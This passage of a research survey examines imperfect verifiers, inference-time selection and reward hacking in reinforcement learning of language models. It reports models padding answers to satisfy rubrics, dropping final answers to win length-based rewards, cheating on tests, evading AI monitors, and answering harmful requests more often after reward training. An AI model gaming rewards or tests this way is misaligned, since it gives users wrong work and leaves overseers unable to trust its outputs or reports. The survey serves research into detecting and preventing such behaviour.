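Harder tasks also need a stricter verifier. If the verifier accepts every right answer, a task with solve rate p is worth attempting only if the share of wrong answers it accepts is below p/(C(1 − p)). For the hard tasks here, that limit is about 2% at C = 1 and 0.2% at C = 10.

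### Measurements on programming tasks

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) first measured this effect in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used HumanEval, a set of short Python programming tasks with a few tests for each. The original tests were the verifier, and a much larger set, HumanEval+, was used to check whether accepted programs were correct. One false positive was a function that should return the positive numbers in a list. It also converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

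For each model, they generated 200 programs per task and checked them in random order, stopping at the first one that passed the original tests. A correct program scored 1 point, a false positive lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points, and finding no passing program scored 0. They repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the results for every limit up to 200 tries.

The best limit was often under ten tries, even though the calculation treated computing as free. With a penalty of 4 for a wrong answer, it was at most five for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the main comparison. When the penalty was high enough, the best number of tries was zero. The limits were low for the same reason as in the example above. Most tasks were either easy or hard for a given model, and the easy ones were soon finished, so later tries went mainly to tasks where false positives were common.

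With more tries, the false-positive rate rose sharply for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama and Command models. So when the penalty for a wrong answer was low, the best number of tries was much higher for those models. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why the models differed.

They also fitted a simple model with two kinds of task. For Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks were easy, with a solve rate of 0.87, and the rest had a solve rate of 0.13. The verifier rejected 75% of wrong programs. With these figures, the best number of tries is three if the penalty for a false positive is 0.7, two if it is 1, one if it is 2 and zero if it is 10. At a penalty of 10, the same calculation gave zero for almost all the models they studied.

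They also found that a cheap, weak model cannot always replace a strong, expensive one by trying more often. No number of tries will close the gap if the share of the weak model's accepted programs that are correct is lower than the strong model's success rate on a single try. Several models fell below this threshold when compared with GPT-4o. Most of the problem came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks in the analysis, fewer than 90% of the accepted programs were correct.

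The false positives also broke instructions about naming, comments and line length more often than correct programs did, so repairing them may take more work than just fixing the bug.

These results come from models released in 2024 or earlier and from short tasks with tests written by people, so the best limits on attempts will differ for current systems. Stroebl and colleagues also do not estimate the cost of a false positive in any real application. Anyone using their curves has to supply that number, and the best number of attempts can range from zero to dozens depending on it.

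### Weak and strong models

Stroebl and colleagues found that the programs accepted by the tests were more often wrong when they came from weaker models. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reused their data and found that the tests accepted a larger share of the wrong programs from stronger models. That share rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, and across 17 models it tracked accuracy almost perfectly. Iyengar presents this as a replication, but the share of accepted programs that are wrong falls as models get stronger, while the share of wrong programs that are accepted rises.

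Both can be true because Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted answers that are wrong, while Iyengar measured the share of wrong answers that are accepted. Suppose, for illustration, that the weak model writes a correct program 10% of the time, the strong one does so 85% of the time, and the tests accept all correct programs. Out of 1,000 programs, the weak model writes 100 correct ones and 900 wrong ones. About 14 of the wrong ones pass, so about 12% of its accepted programs are wrong. The strong model writes 850 correct ones and 150 wrong ones. About 47 of the wrong ones pass, so about 5% of its accepted programs are wrong.

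Bayes' rule gives the general relation. If the verifier accepts all right answers and a share f of wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

(1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f).

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on training models for mathematical reasoning, shows that this falls as the solve rate p rises, provided f stays the same, but Iyengar's result shows that it does not. In the illustration, the strong model's higher solve rate outweighs its higher f, but it need not do so on every task.

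Whether to attempt a task depends on the share of accepted answers that are wrong, because that share determines a/w. The weak model in the illustration is worth using for penalties of up to about 7 per false positive, and the strong one for penalties of up to about 18. The share of wrong answers that pass matters when a developer changes models, because a false-positive rate measured on the old model's mistakes may be far too low for the new one's.

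Verifiers that give a score can partly avoid letting through more of a larger model's mistakes, because their passing score can be adjusted. Iyengar used mathematics problems to compare how 19 reward models scored wrong answers from two Llama 3.1 models. With a fixed passing score, 16 of the 19 let through more of the larger model's mistakes than of the smaller model's. When Iyengar reset the passing score so that 90% of each Llama model's correct answers passed, only 9 did. A test suite that only passes or fails a program has no passing score to adjust.

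### Choosing the number of tries from a pilot

Iyengar's main aim was to plan a fixed budget. A developer has to decide how many answers to generate, which models to use and how much to spend on checking. The planning method, called SPLIT, starts from the probability of returning a right answer,

(a/s)(1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

This is the earlier formula with C set to zero. Iyengar derives it for a system that draws all N answers and picks one of the accepted ones at random. That is equivalent to taking the first accepted answer in a random order, so the formula also covers a system that stops at the first accepted answer. As N grows, the probability of success approaches a/s, the share of accepted answers that are right.

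The average success rate isn't enough to predict how much repeated attempts will help, because some tasks are much harder than others. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gets the right answer on 27% of tries across 128 competition mathematics problems from the MATH benchmark. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would include a right answer 96% of the time. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. Models also tend to fail on the same problems, which limits the gain from adding a second model. Mixing Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B would gain 5 percentage points if their failures were independent, but the actual gain is 1.6.

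SPLIT estimates these differences from a pilot, typically 8 to 64 answers per task, with labels showing which are correct and which the verifier accepts. It then predicts the success rate of each possible plan and picks the best one within the budget. Iyengar calibrated it on half the tasks in each dataset and tested it on the other half. He measured *regret*, the number of percentage points by which the chosen plan falls short of the best plan in hindsight.

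| Tasks and verifier | SPLIT's regret | Regret of simple rules |
|---|---|---|
| MATH problems, simulated verifier | 0.54 | Always use the strongest model: 12.35 |
| CodeContests programming problems, public tests | 0.62 | Always use the strongest model: 0.94 |
| MATH-500 problems, language-model judges | 0.06 | One judge: 0.10; nine judges: 1.69 |
| GPQA graduate-level science questions, language-model judges | 0.02 | One judge: 2.58; nine judges: 3.84 |
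| SWE-bench Verified software repairs, scored by a model | 0.33 | Fixed passing score: 2.62; no verifier: 3.58 |

The 12-point gap on MATH is inflated by small budgets, where the strongest model was too expensive to run even once and the simple rule therefore returned nothing. A developer would presumably notice and use a cheaper model. On CodeContests with real tests, the difference between SPLIT and the strongest-model rule was not statistically significant. The figure for software repairs comes from the best version of SPLIT for that data. Another version had a regret of 2.36, and choosing between the two automatically gave 0.56. None of these figures include the cost of the labelled pilot.

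SPLIT can choose a good plan even when its forecasts are poor. On MATH, its largest forecast error averaged 11.1 points, but most of the error was common to all plans, so it had little effect on their ranking.

That advantage shrinks when wrong answers are penalised. Iyengar counts a wrong answer and no answer as equal failures, so making more tries never lowers the success rate. Once C, the penalty for a wrong answer, is above zero, a developer can also choose to attempt nothing, which is worth exactly zero. An error shared by the estimates for all the other plans can then lead the developer to attempt tasks that should be left alone. The pilot provides enough information to include C, since the chance of returning a wrong answer is the chance of accepting any answer minus the chance of success, but Iyengar does not test this.

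With a single attempt per software issue, returning every repair resolved 32.5% of issues. Rejecting repairs below a fixed score reduced this to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct repairs and there was no second attempt to replace them. The verifier did harm by Iyengar's measure, but without it 67.5% of the returned repairs were wrong. At C = 1, the verifier would be worth using if it stopped more than about 11% of those wrong repairs.

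Counting only right answers can make a worse verifier look better. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) studies systems that share a limited number of tries across a set of problems. Some stay on each problem until the verifier accepts an answer. At intermediate budgets, these systems solved more problems when the verifier sometimes accepted wrong answers, because these false positives let them move on from hard problems sooner. The count of solved problems leaves out the wrong answers they returned.

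### When more judges lower the quality

A developer might try to reduce false positives by asking several judges and taking a majority vote. This works well if the judges make independent mistakes. But if most judges accept the same wrong answer, a majority vote is more likely to accept it than a single judge would be.

Iyengar gives an exact condition. Let T₁ and F₁ be the shares of right and wrong answers that a single judge accepts, and Tₖ and Fₖ the shares that a majority of k judges accepts. On a given task, voting lowers the share of accepted answers that are right if

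Fₖ/F₁ > Tₖ/T₁.

In one of Iyengar's examples, 40% of answers are right, and 90% of those always pass. Among the wrong answers, 60% are plausible, and a judge accepts these 75% of the time and the rest 5% of the time. A single judge therefore accepts 47% of wrong answers, while a very large panel accepts 60%, because it accepts every plausible one and no others. Moving from one judge to the panel lowers the share of accepted answers that are right from 56% to 50%, and lowers the highest penalty for a wrong answer at which the task is worth attempting from about 1.28 to 1.

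Iyengar tested this with eight language-model judges. On MATH-500, at least six of the eight accepted a third of the wrong answers. Going from one judge call to nine raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%, and the share of right answers accepted from 93.1% to 95.5%. The extra calls barely changed the success rate (by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points), though each cost as much as generating another answer. On GPQA, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the success rate by 1.2 points with 4 candidate answers and 4.8 points with 64. Developers have to test the judges on their own task to know which result to expect.

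### Returning the highest-scoring answer

If the verifier gives scores, a system can generate n answers and pick the highest-scoring one (best-of-n) instead of stopping at the first acceptable answer. With many attempts, the result then depends on what share of the top-scoring answers are right. Iyengar found that one combined score gave 86–93% right answers on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for the judges. On GPQA, the same score gave only about 43%, less than a single judge call.

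A penalty for wrong answers has a different effect here, because the system always returns an answer. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer loses C, and a share q of the answers is right, the value per task is q − C(1 − q), or (1 + C)q − C. This rises with q, so the number of tries that maximises q also maximises value, whatever the penalty. The penalty determines whether to use the system at all, and how much computing a small gain in accuracy is worth.

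Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study where that maximum lies. They replace each answer's proxy score with its rank u, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. If r(u) is the average true value of answers at rank u, best-of-n has an average true value of

∫ r(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. According to their theorem, this average either moves in one direction as n grows or turns exactly once. It can therefore have four shapes, which are steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and steady decline.

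In their main illustration, r(u) is proportional to u¹²(1 − u) and peaks at 1, near the 92nd percentile. A single answer has an average true value of 0.19. The average rises to a peak of 0.68 with 12 or 13 answers, then falls to 0.32 with 80 and back to 0.19 with 156.

The theorem that Khalaf and colleagues call "Inevitability of Reward Hacking" allows for steady improvement, which is one of its four shapes and occurs whenever higher-ranked answers are better throughout. With very large n, best-of-n returns answers from the top ranks, so the long-run direction depends on whether true value is rising or falling there. To tell whether the first few tries help, Khalaf and colleagues look at the slope of r(u) at the lowest ranks, but that slope is not a reliable guide when n starts at one. Suppose true value climbs from 0 to 1 by the 20th percentile and then falls steadily to 0 at the top. A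 single answer averages 0.5 and the best of two averages only 0.4, even though true value rises at the lowest ranks.

The theorem also needs a stronger assumption than the paper states. The paper allows any bounded true value, but the proof applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with n. The conclusion holds if r(u) has a single peak or a single dip, but it can fail with two peaks. For example, if answers are worth 1 between the 50th and 90th percentiles and between the 99.9th and 99.99th, and 0 elsewhere, best-of-n averages 0.61 at n = 3, 0.05 at n = 50 and 0.70 at n = 2,500, then falls again. A developer who stopped at the first peak would miss the higher one, which takes more than 800 times as many answers to reach.

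Khalaf and colleagues turn the theorem into a method called HedgeTune. It needs a set of answers with both a proxy score and a true score. The method converts the proxy scores to ranks and finds the n at which

∫ r(u)(1 + n log u)uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

The slope of the average true value is zero at the turning point. The factor 1 + n log u is positive for ranks above e^(−1/n) and negative for ranks below it. At n = 10, the dividing line is about the 90th percentile, so a small increase in n moves probability from answers below that line to answers above it. At the turning point, this shift gains as much true value as it loses.

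HedgeTune can reuse one batch of scored answers for every n, because changing n only changes how often each answer wins. But the estimate becomes unreliable when n is large. At n = 100, the winner comes from the top 1% of answers 63% of the time, so with 1,000 scored answers, ten of them get most of the weight in the estimate. The same batch can also be used to estimate the average for every n, which would reveal a second peak that a search for a single solution might miss.

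The method also needs true scores, which are often too expensive to collect widely. Khalaf and colleagues suggest calibrating once with a language-model judge or a stronger reward model. This gives the turning point for the judge's or reward model's score, which may differ from the turning point for what people want.

In their more realistic experiment, they trained reward models with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger reward model. The labels were all correct in some runs and 25% wrong in others. They then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs the larger model's score rose and then fell, and stopping at the peak avoided the loss. In others the small model's scores conflicted with the larger model's from the start, so it was best not to select at all.

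### Checkers that accept no wrong answers

Some verifiers are exact. A proof checker, for example, accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from the rules. For such a verifier, w is zero, and the net value of N tries on a task, leaving out computing costs, is 1 − (1 − a)ᴺ. This value doesn't depend on C, so no task is too hard to attempt and extra tries never reduce the value.

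With an exact checker, the earlier mixture of easy and hard tasks has a net value of 0.41 with one try, 0.50 with two and 0.53 with three. As the number of tries grows, the net value approaches 1 instead of 0.15, so the only reason to stop is the cost of the tries. After several failures the task is almost certainly a hard one, with a 2% chance of success per try, so another try is worth making if it costs less than about 0.02.

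A checker that never accepts a wrong answer can still reject some correct ones, for instance by running out of time. Stroebl and colleagues regard this as a smaller problem than accepting wrong answers, because the system can make more attempts until a correct answer passes.

The guarantee covers only what the checker examines. Many mathematics benchmarks compare the final answer with a known solution, which checks the answer accurately but not the reasoning. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people read the solutions behind correct final answers. Some contained invalid steps, unjustified assumptions or calculation errors that did not affect the result. The gap between the automatic and human scores persisted as the number of samples grew, and for the model tested across three benchmarks, flawed solutions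 were more common on harder problems. These flaws don't matter to someone who needs only the final answer, but they do matter to someone who wants a valid argument or plans to train another model on the solutions.

Formal proofs remove that gap, but someone first has to translate the problem into the formal language, which Wang and colleagues described in 2025 as a significant challenge. If the translation is wrong, the checker can accept a valid proof of a different statement, and generating more proofs will not reveal the mistake.

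## What does further training do to the true objective in recent reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, unlike choosing among its answers, so whatever the score wrongly rewards becomes more common across the model's later answers. Gao and colleagues found that when the score came from a reward model, training past a certain point made the true objective worse. Developers now also score answers with lists of criteria, formulas and automatic checks, and several groups have tracked such scores alongside a measure not used in training.

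*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describe models trained to answer medical and science questions. *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) uses legal questions, and *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a model that searches a text collection for answers.

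| Run | Reward in training | Independent measure | Where the two part | What happens to the independent measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, medical; Qwen3-8B | Criteria marked by GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6's marks on new questions | About step 240 | Peaks at 31.2%, averages 28.2% over steps 400–600 |
| Yang and colleagues, science; Qwen3-8B | As above | As above | About step 200 | Peaks at 67.5%, about 46% at step 600 |
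| Mahmoud and colleagues, medical, weak judge; Qwen2.5-7B | Criteria marked by GPT-4o-mini | HealthBench, a medical benchmark | Step 200 | Peaks at 0.293, loses a quarter of its gain by step 450 |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, medical, strong judge; Qwen2.5-7B | Criteria marked by GPT-OSS-120B | HealthBench | They do not part | Still rising at the end, at 0.316 |
| Sahoo and Shenk; Qwen3-8B | Formula for citations, legal terms and length | Correct yes-or-no answers | Within the first 45 of 476 steps | Falls from 50.0% to 7.2% |
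| Verma; a model with 4 billion parameters | Sum of five scores | Exactly correct answers | Between steps 500 and 1,000 | Falls from about 26.8% to 19.9% |

The losses in the last column have different baselines. In Mahmoud and colleagues' run with the weak judge, the model kept three quarters of its gain, so training still helped overall by that measure. The legal model ended far below its starting level.

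### Scoring answers with a rubric

A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria for one question. A judge model marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share marked as met. One rubric in Yang and colleagues' training data has 16 criteria for a question about the age at which children get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Some concern the correct ages, but one requires two synonyms for the injury to appear at least twice each, and another requires the facts about older children to be in a section titled "Upper Age Limit". Those two criteria partly reward repeating terms and adding a heading, which do not make an answer more accurate.

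Every 20 steps, Yang and colleagues tested the model on questions from outside the training data. GPT-4o-mini, which also supplied the training rewards, graded the answers, and so did Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs at least 20 times as much per token. In the medical run, the score GPT-4o-mini gave rose to 72% while the score Claude gave fell, and the gap between them grew from 29 points to as much as 44.

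A constant bias in either judge could not produce this pattern, because it would move a whole curve up or down without changing its shape. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a bias that changes with the model's answers could produce it, so they also examined the answers. Late in training, these consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which satisfy criteria about structure but add little content. In the science run, every late answer also reached the length limit, so part of the 21.5-point fall may come from answers that were cut off.

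The medical score falls much less, by about three points. Its peak is also the best of about thirty readings, so it is probably a little too high because of the optimizer's curse.

### Leaving out part of the rubric

Yang and colleagues' remedy, *rubric dropout*, removes a random part of the rubric from the reward at every training step. It always keeps at least three criteria, and the tests still use the full rubric. The method needs no extra calls because the judge already marks all the criteria in one call.

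The training method is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of answers, 16 in this case. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and makes answers with a positive result more likely. All 16 answers must therefore be graded on the same shortened rubric, since otherwise an answer could score higher because its criteria were easier.

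Suppose two answers each score four points above their group's average on the full rubric. The first leads because of a single heavy criterion, such as being well organised, and the second because of four criteria worth one point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average two points. But the first lead is always either zero or four points, so its standard deviation is two, compared with one for the second.

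In general, if an answer's lead on criterion k is δₖ and the criterion has weight wₖ, dropping each criterion with probability f multiplies the average lead by 1 − f and adds a variance of

f(1 − f) · Σ wₖ²δₖ².

This describes the lead before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The factor 1 − f is the same for every answer, so on average dropout does not lower a shortcut's reward relative to a good answer's, but it does make the reward for relying on one criterion less dependable. Yang and colleagues suggest, as an intuition rather than an established mechanism, that the extra noise slows the learning of shortcuts more than it slows broad improvement.

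The results are consistent with dropout slowing the problem without removing its cause. With half the criteria left out, the science score averaged 57.4% over steps 400–600, compared with 50.4% without dropout, and the medical score averaged 30.1%, compared with 28.2%. Dropout recovered about two fifths of the science score's shortfall from the peak and nearly two thirds of the medical score's. Even with dropout, the science score fell by 16.4 points after its own peak. Extending the 8-billion-parameter runs to two passes through the data did not close the gap between training with and without dropout.

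Stopping the ordinary science run near step 200, a third of the way through training, would have produced a model scoring about 67%, ten points above the later average with dropout. Knowing when to stop requires occasional grades from the stronger judge, so dropout is more useful to a developer who cannot get those grades or has another reason to keep training.

The medical gain is also uncertain because Yang and colleagues ran nearly every setting only once. The exception was the 4-billion-parameter medical model with half the criteria left out, which they trained twice. One run averaged 26.2%, three points above the 23.2% without dropout, while the other averaged 23.1%, which is no gain. The seven-point gain in science is larger than this variation, but it also comes from a single pair of runs.

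Some rubrics contain several criteria that reward nearly the same thing. The rubric for nursemaid's elbow has three about the injury becoming rare after about age five. If eight of its 16 criteria are dropped at random, all three are removed only one time in ten, so an answer that repeats this point usually still gets credit for it. *Block dropout* groups similar criteria in advance and removes the criteria in a group together. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout across three model sizes and both subjects. But the 2.8-point lead, for the 4-billion-parameter medical model, compares the later run of each method. In the earlier runs, block dropout was 1.1 points behind.

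### A run with no decline

Mahmoud and colleagues' two medical runs used the same starting model, questions, rubrics and settings, and differed only in the judge that supplied the rewards. The HealthBench score peaked at step 200 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but was still rising at the last checkpoint with GPT-OSS-120B.

To find out why, the researchers had three stronger models check the criteria that the training judge had newly credited. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three models rejected it. In the medical run with the weak judge, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

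The difference between the judges was smaller before training. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted two to four times as many criteria as GPT-OSS-120B, depending on the subject. During training, it gave about seven times as many wrong credits. The two counts use slightly different definitions of an error, but they suggest that a test on ordinary answers can understate the benefit of a better judge. Both judges made similar kinds of mistake, giving credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or was merely on the right topic.

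However, by other measures the model got worse during this run. Mahmoud and colleagues also asked the three stronger models to compare the final medical model with the untrained one. When the judges had the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

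The rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight is on things an answer should contain and less than 9% on errors and other things to avoid. Longer answers with more claims therefore tend to score better, even if more of the claims are wrong. HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, and about three quarters of its weight is on things to include, so it can miss the same losses. Yang and colleagues' stronger judge used rubrics too, and its scores may understate the fall in overall quality for the same reason.

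The better judge still helped, since overall quality fell about twice as much with the weak judge in medicine and about five times as much in science. But whether the trained model is better than the untrained one depends on whether users want the most complete answer or a shorter, more accurate one. Here other AI models decided which was better, and answer length may have biased their decisions.

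### Answers that look more like a lawyer's

Sahoo and Shenk trained a model on yes-or-no questions about topics such as jurisdiction, evidence and contracts, using a reward that did not depend on whether an answer was correct. The reward gave a weight of 1 to the number of citations, 0.7 to legal terms and 0.3 to length, each measured in standard deviations from the original model's average and capped at three.

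The average response grew from 107 words to 193 and contained about ten times as many citations and legal terms. Accuracy on 320 new questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, almost entirely because the share of responses with a clear yes or no fell from 90.0% to 10.9%.

Much of this came from how the task was set up. The instructions asked for the answer on the last line, and the system cut off every response at 256 tokens. But the reward kept rising with length up to about 308 words, which is more than 256 tokens can hold. Responses grew until they reached the limit, leaving no room for the answer. Sahoo and Shenk say they cannot yet tell whether the model also learned to avoid committing to an answer, which a test with a higher limit would settle.

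They also prove that never answering is the best policy for this reward. Without a length limit, though, an equally long response that ended with an answer would score just as well, so answering lowered the score only because of the limit.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether legal reasoning got worse. Among responses that contained an answer, the share that were correct rose from 55.6% to 65.7%, but only 35 of the trained model's responses contained one. On a smaller set of 84 questions, the trained model answered five and got one right.

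The fall in accuracy also exaggerates the loss in net value if wrong answers do harm. Before training, the model gave 160 right answers and 128 wrong ones; afterwards, it gave 23 right and 12 wrong. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, net value fell from 32 to 11. If a wrong answer does more than about 1.2 times as much harm, the trained model comes out ahead, because the original was right only slightly more often than it was wrong, and the trained one usually gives no definite answer. This calculation leaves out the time people would spend reading long responses that reach no conclusion.

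### A search agent with five rewards

Verma's model answered factual questions by searching a fixed collection of texts. The main part of its reward was the *F1 score*, which measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer. If the correct answer is "Paris" and the model writes "Paris, France", half its words are right and no correct word is missing, so F1 is 0.67, while *exact match*, the independent measure, is 0.

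The reward added a bonus for *grounding*, meaning that the answer's words appeared in the passages the model had found. It subtracted penalties for each search, repeated queries and badly formed search commands. Average exact match fell from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9% at step 1,000, when the total reward was about 0.50 and the grounding measure about 88%.

According to Verma, the model could earn the grounding bonus and avoid the penalties without getting the answer right, because a phrase copied from an irrelevant passage still counts as grounded. The run broke down at step 1,302 as responses grew too long. With the length limit doubled, it broke down again at step 1,416, so the limit was probably not the main cause here, unlike in the legal case.

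Verma then changed the reward so that the four additional parts counted only to the extent that the answer was correct, and reports that this ended the problem. The new reward is

F1 + g · (grounding − penalties), with g = F1/(1 + e^(−F1)).

The factor g is 0 for a completely wrong answer and 0.73 for a perfect one. A wrong answer therefore receives neither the grounding bonus nor the penalties for wasted searches, so the new reward does not discourage a model from searching too much on questions it will get wrong.

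The size of the original fall is uncertain. Verma later evaluated the best version of the agent twice, with 500 questions per dataset each time, and got averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. That unexplained 7.7-point difference is larger than the 6.9-point fall between steps 500 and 1,000. The case is clearer as an illustration of how a sum of rewards can mislead than as a measurement of the harm.

Removing the extra rewards did not solve the problem either. Verma's run with F1 alone broke down after about 600 steps, making many unnecessary searches. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) compares F1 with exact match as the only reward. Training with F1 was less stable and produced answers about 18% longer, and the resulting model scored worse on both measures, including F1. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), adding a bonus for correct formatting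 gave the highest training reward but the lowest exact-match rate during training, at 20.5%, compared with 21.9% for F1 alone. That gap is too small to show that the bonus did harm, but the result shows that a reward can rise just because it also counts something other than correct answers.

### What do these cases have in common?

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes the *Proxy Compression Hypothesis* as a common explanation for reward hacking. People value an answer for many features, such as truth, tone and safety. An evaluator reduces these to a simple score, so answers of very different value can get the same one. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated argument may score the same because both end in the correct number.

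According to the hypothesis, three processes together produce reward hacking. Compression creates blind spots, strong optimisation pushes the policy into them because high scores are easier to get there, and repeatedly adjusting the policy and evaluator to each other can make the blind spots permanent. The first two fit the runs above well. The legal formula gave the same score with or without an answer, and the medical rubrics gave little weight to errors. The third is evidently not necessary, since every run in the table that declined had a fixed evaluator.

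The hypothesis is hard to test in its general form because every reward compresses something, and the hypothesis doesn't specify how much compression is too much or at which training step the true objective should start to fall. The search agents are evidence against one natural prediction, that a reward does more harm when it discards more information. Exact match discards more than F1 because it gives no credit for partly correct answers, yet it was the better reward in one of the comparisons above. The harm seems to depend on which answers a reward treats as equal and how easily a model can produce the bad ones among them.

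Researchers can test that narrower idea by deliberately creating a blind spot. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system that gives a judge a known bias and tracks how training exploits it. If the idea is right, answers should drift towards that bias only when the judge has it. This result would support the roles of blind spots and optimisation without confirming the rest of the hypothesis. Mahmoud and colleagues' paired runs are a similar test, although their two judges differed in many ways at once.

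### Misbehaviour outside the trained task

Wang and colleagues also warn that a model trained on harmless-looking shortcuts may go on to deceive people or evade oversight in other tasks. If so, people tracking only the original task would miss some of the harm caused by a flawed reward.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested this with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They trained it on programming tasks in which it could earn the reward by cheating. They then gave it new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so only a program that cheated could pass. On one set of these tasks, the model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%.

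The effects elsewhere were small. The model took harmful actions slightly more often in simulated work as an agent and was slightly less accurate on difficult science questions. Flagrant misalignment, such as malicious answers to unrelated questions, stayed near zero. A version that had also been trained to follow a written set of principles lied more often after the programming tasks, but lying also rose after training on ordinary bug-fixing tasks, so the cheating may not have been the cause.

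This additional training, which included a rule against gaming evaluations, did not prevent the cheating. Devoting about a quarter of the later training to questions about the principles did not prevent it either. But on tasks unlike the programming ones, such as writing a thank-you note for a grader that counts words like "grateful", the models with the additional training cheated about half as often as the original model did after the same reinforcement learning.

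However, on a set of larger software tasks, monitors caught a smaller share of cheating by the models given additional training than of cheating by the original model. Khursheed and colleagues tested three monitors, each an AI model set to raise false alarms 2% of the time, and all three showed the same pattern. The models with additional training seemed to cheat on tasks where cheating was harder to recognise. Anyone who relies on such monitors would have to weigh the missed cases, or the extra checking, against the gain from training.

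A second experiment produced larger side effects. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. Within 60 steps, the share of these it answered harmfully rose from 8% to 82%. It also answered harmful requests rewritten as computer code somewhat more often, but plainly worded ones hardly more often. Every version of the model took harmful actions more often in the simulated agent work.

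These results come from one fairly small model, and both rewards were deliberately designed to reinforce misbehaviour. The results could differ with a larger model or a reward that has only occasional loopholes. In these experiments, the misbehaviour spread mainly to tasks that resembled the training tasks, so a developer who finds a loophole in a reward should test similar tasks first.

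## Does a more capable optimiser do more damage with the same proxy?

A larger or better-trained model may find loopholes that a weaker one misses, but it may also better understand what its developers wanted. Developers often keep the same reward or test suite when they replace a model. If the effect of the extra loopholes outweighs that of the better understanding, a proxy that worked well with the old model can become harmful with the new one.

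### Early experiments with larger agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents by reinforcement learning in four simulated environments: road traffic with a few self-driving cars, a city's response to COVID-19, the Atari game Riverraid, and insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes. They wrote nine flawed proxies and, for each, compared agents whose neural networks differed in size by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

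| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Did true reward fall in larger agents? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | – |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Too little weight on health | No | – |
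| COVID-19 | No weight on political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | – |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | No | – |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

When the proxy was average speed, smaller networks merged a self-driving car onto the main road, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car before it could merge. This raised the average speed, because most cars were already on the main road, but it also raised the average commute time, because the stopped car's passengers were stuck. Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change in behaviour a *phase transition*. A developer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning of it.

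A larger network usually also gets a higher proxy score, so the harm could come from pushing the proxy further. But in some of the other tests, the true reward fell while the proxy score stayed roughly the same. This happened with finer control over the cars' acceleration and, to a lesser extent, with more testing for infections in the COVID-19 environment.

Greater capability sometimes helped. With the penalty for shooting, larger Riverraid agents flew more skilfully, survived longer and collected more points, which were the true reward. Whether the larger insulin agents did harm depends on what the patient wants. They reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and Pan and colleagues took minimising the patient's expected cost as the true objective. At their prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, the larger agents' treatment costs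 more only if it uses over 4,200 extra units for each visit it prevents. A patient who cares mainly about health might prefer that treatment even if it costs more.

These networks were tiny by current standards. In the average-speed case, the small policy that Pan and colleagues treated as trustworthy had one hidden layer of four units. Their comparison of larger agents with smaller ones also doesn't show whether the larger agents did worse than no agent at all.

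### How much must a safe proxy convey?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a general argument that capability is dangerous. They study *consequentialist* rewards, which depend only on the outcome. Such a reward lets a designer ask for a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but it leaves the choice of method to the agent.

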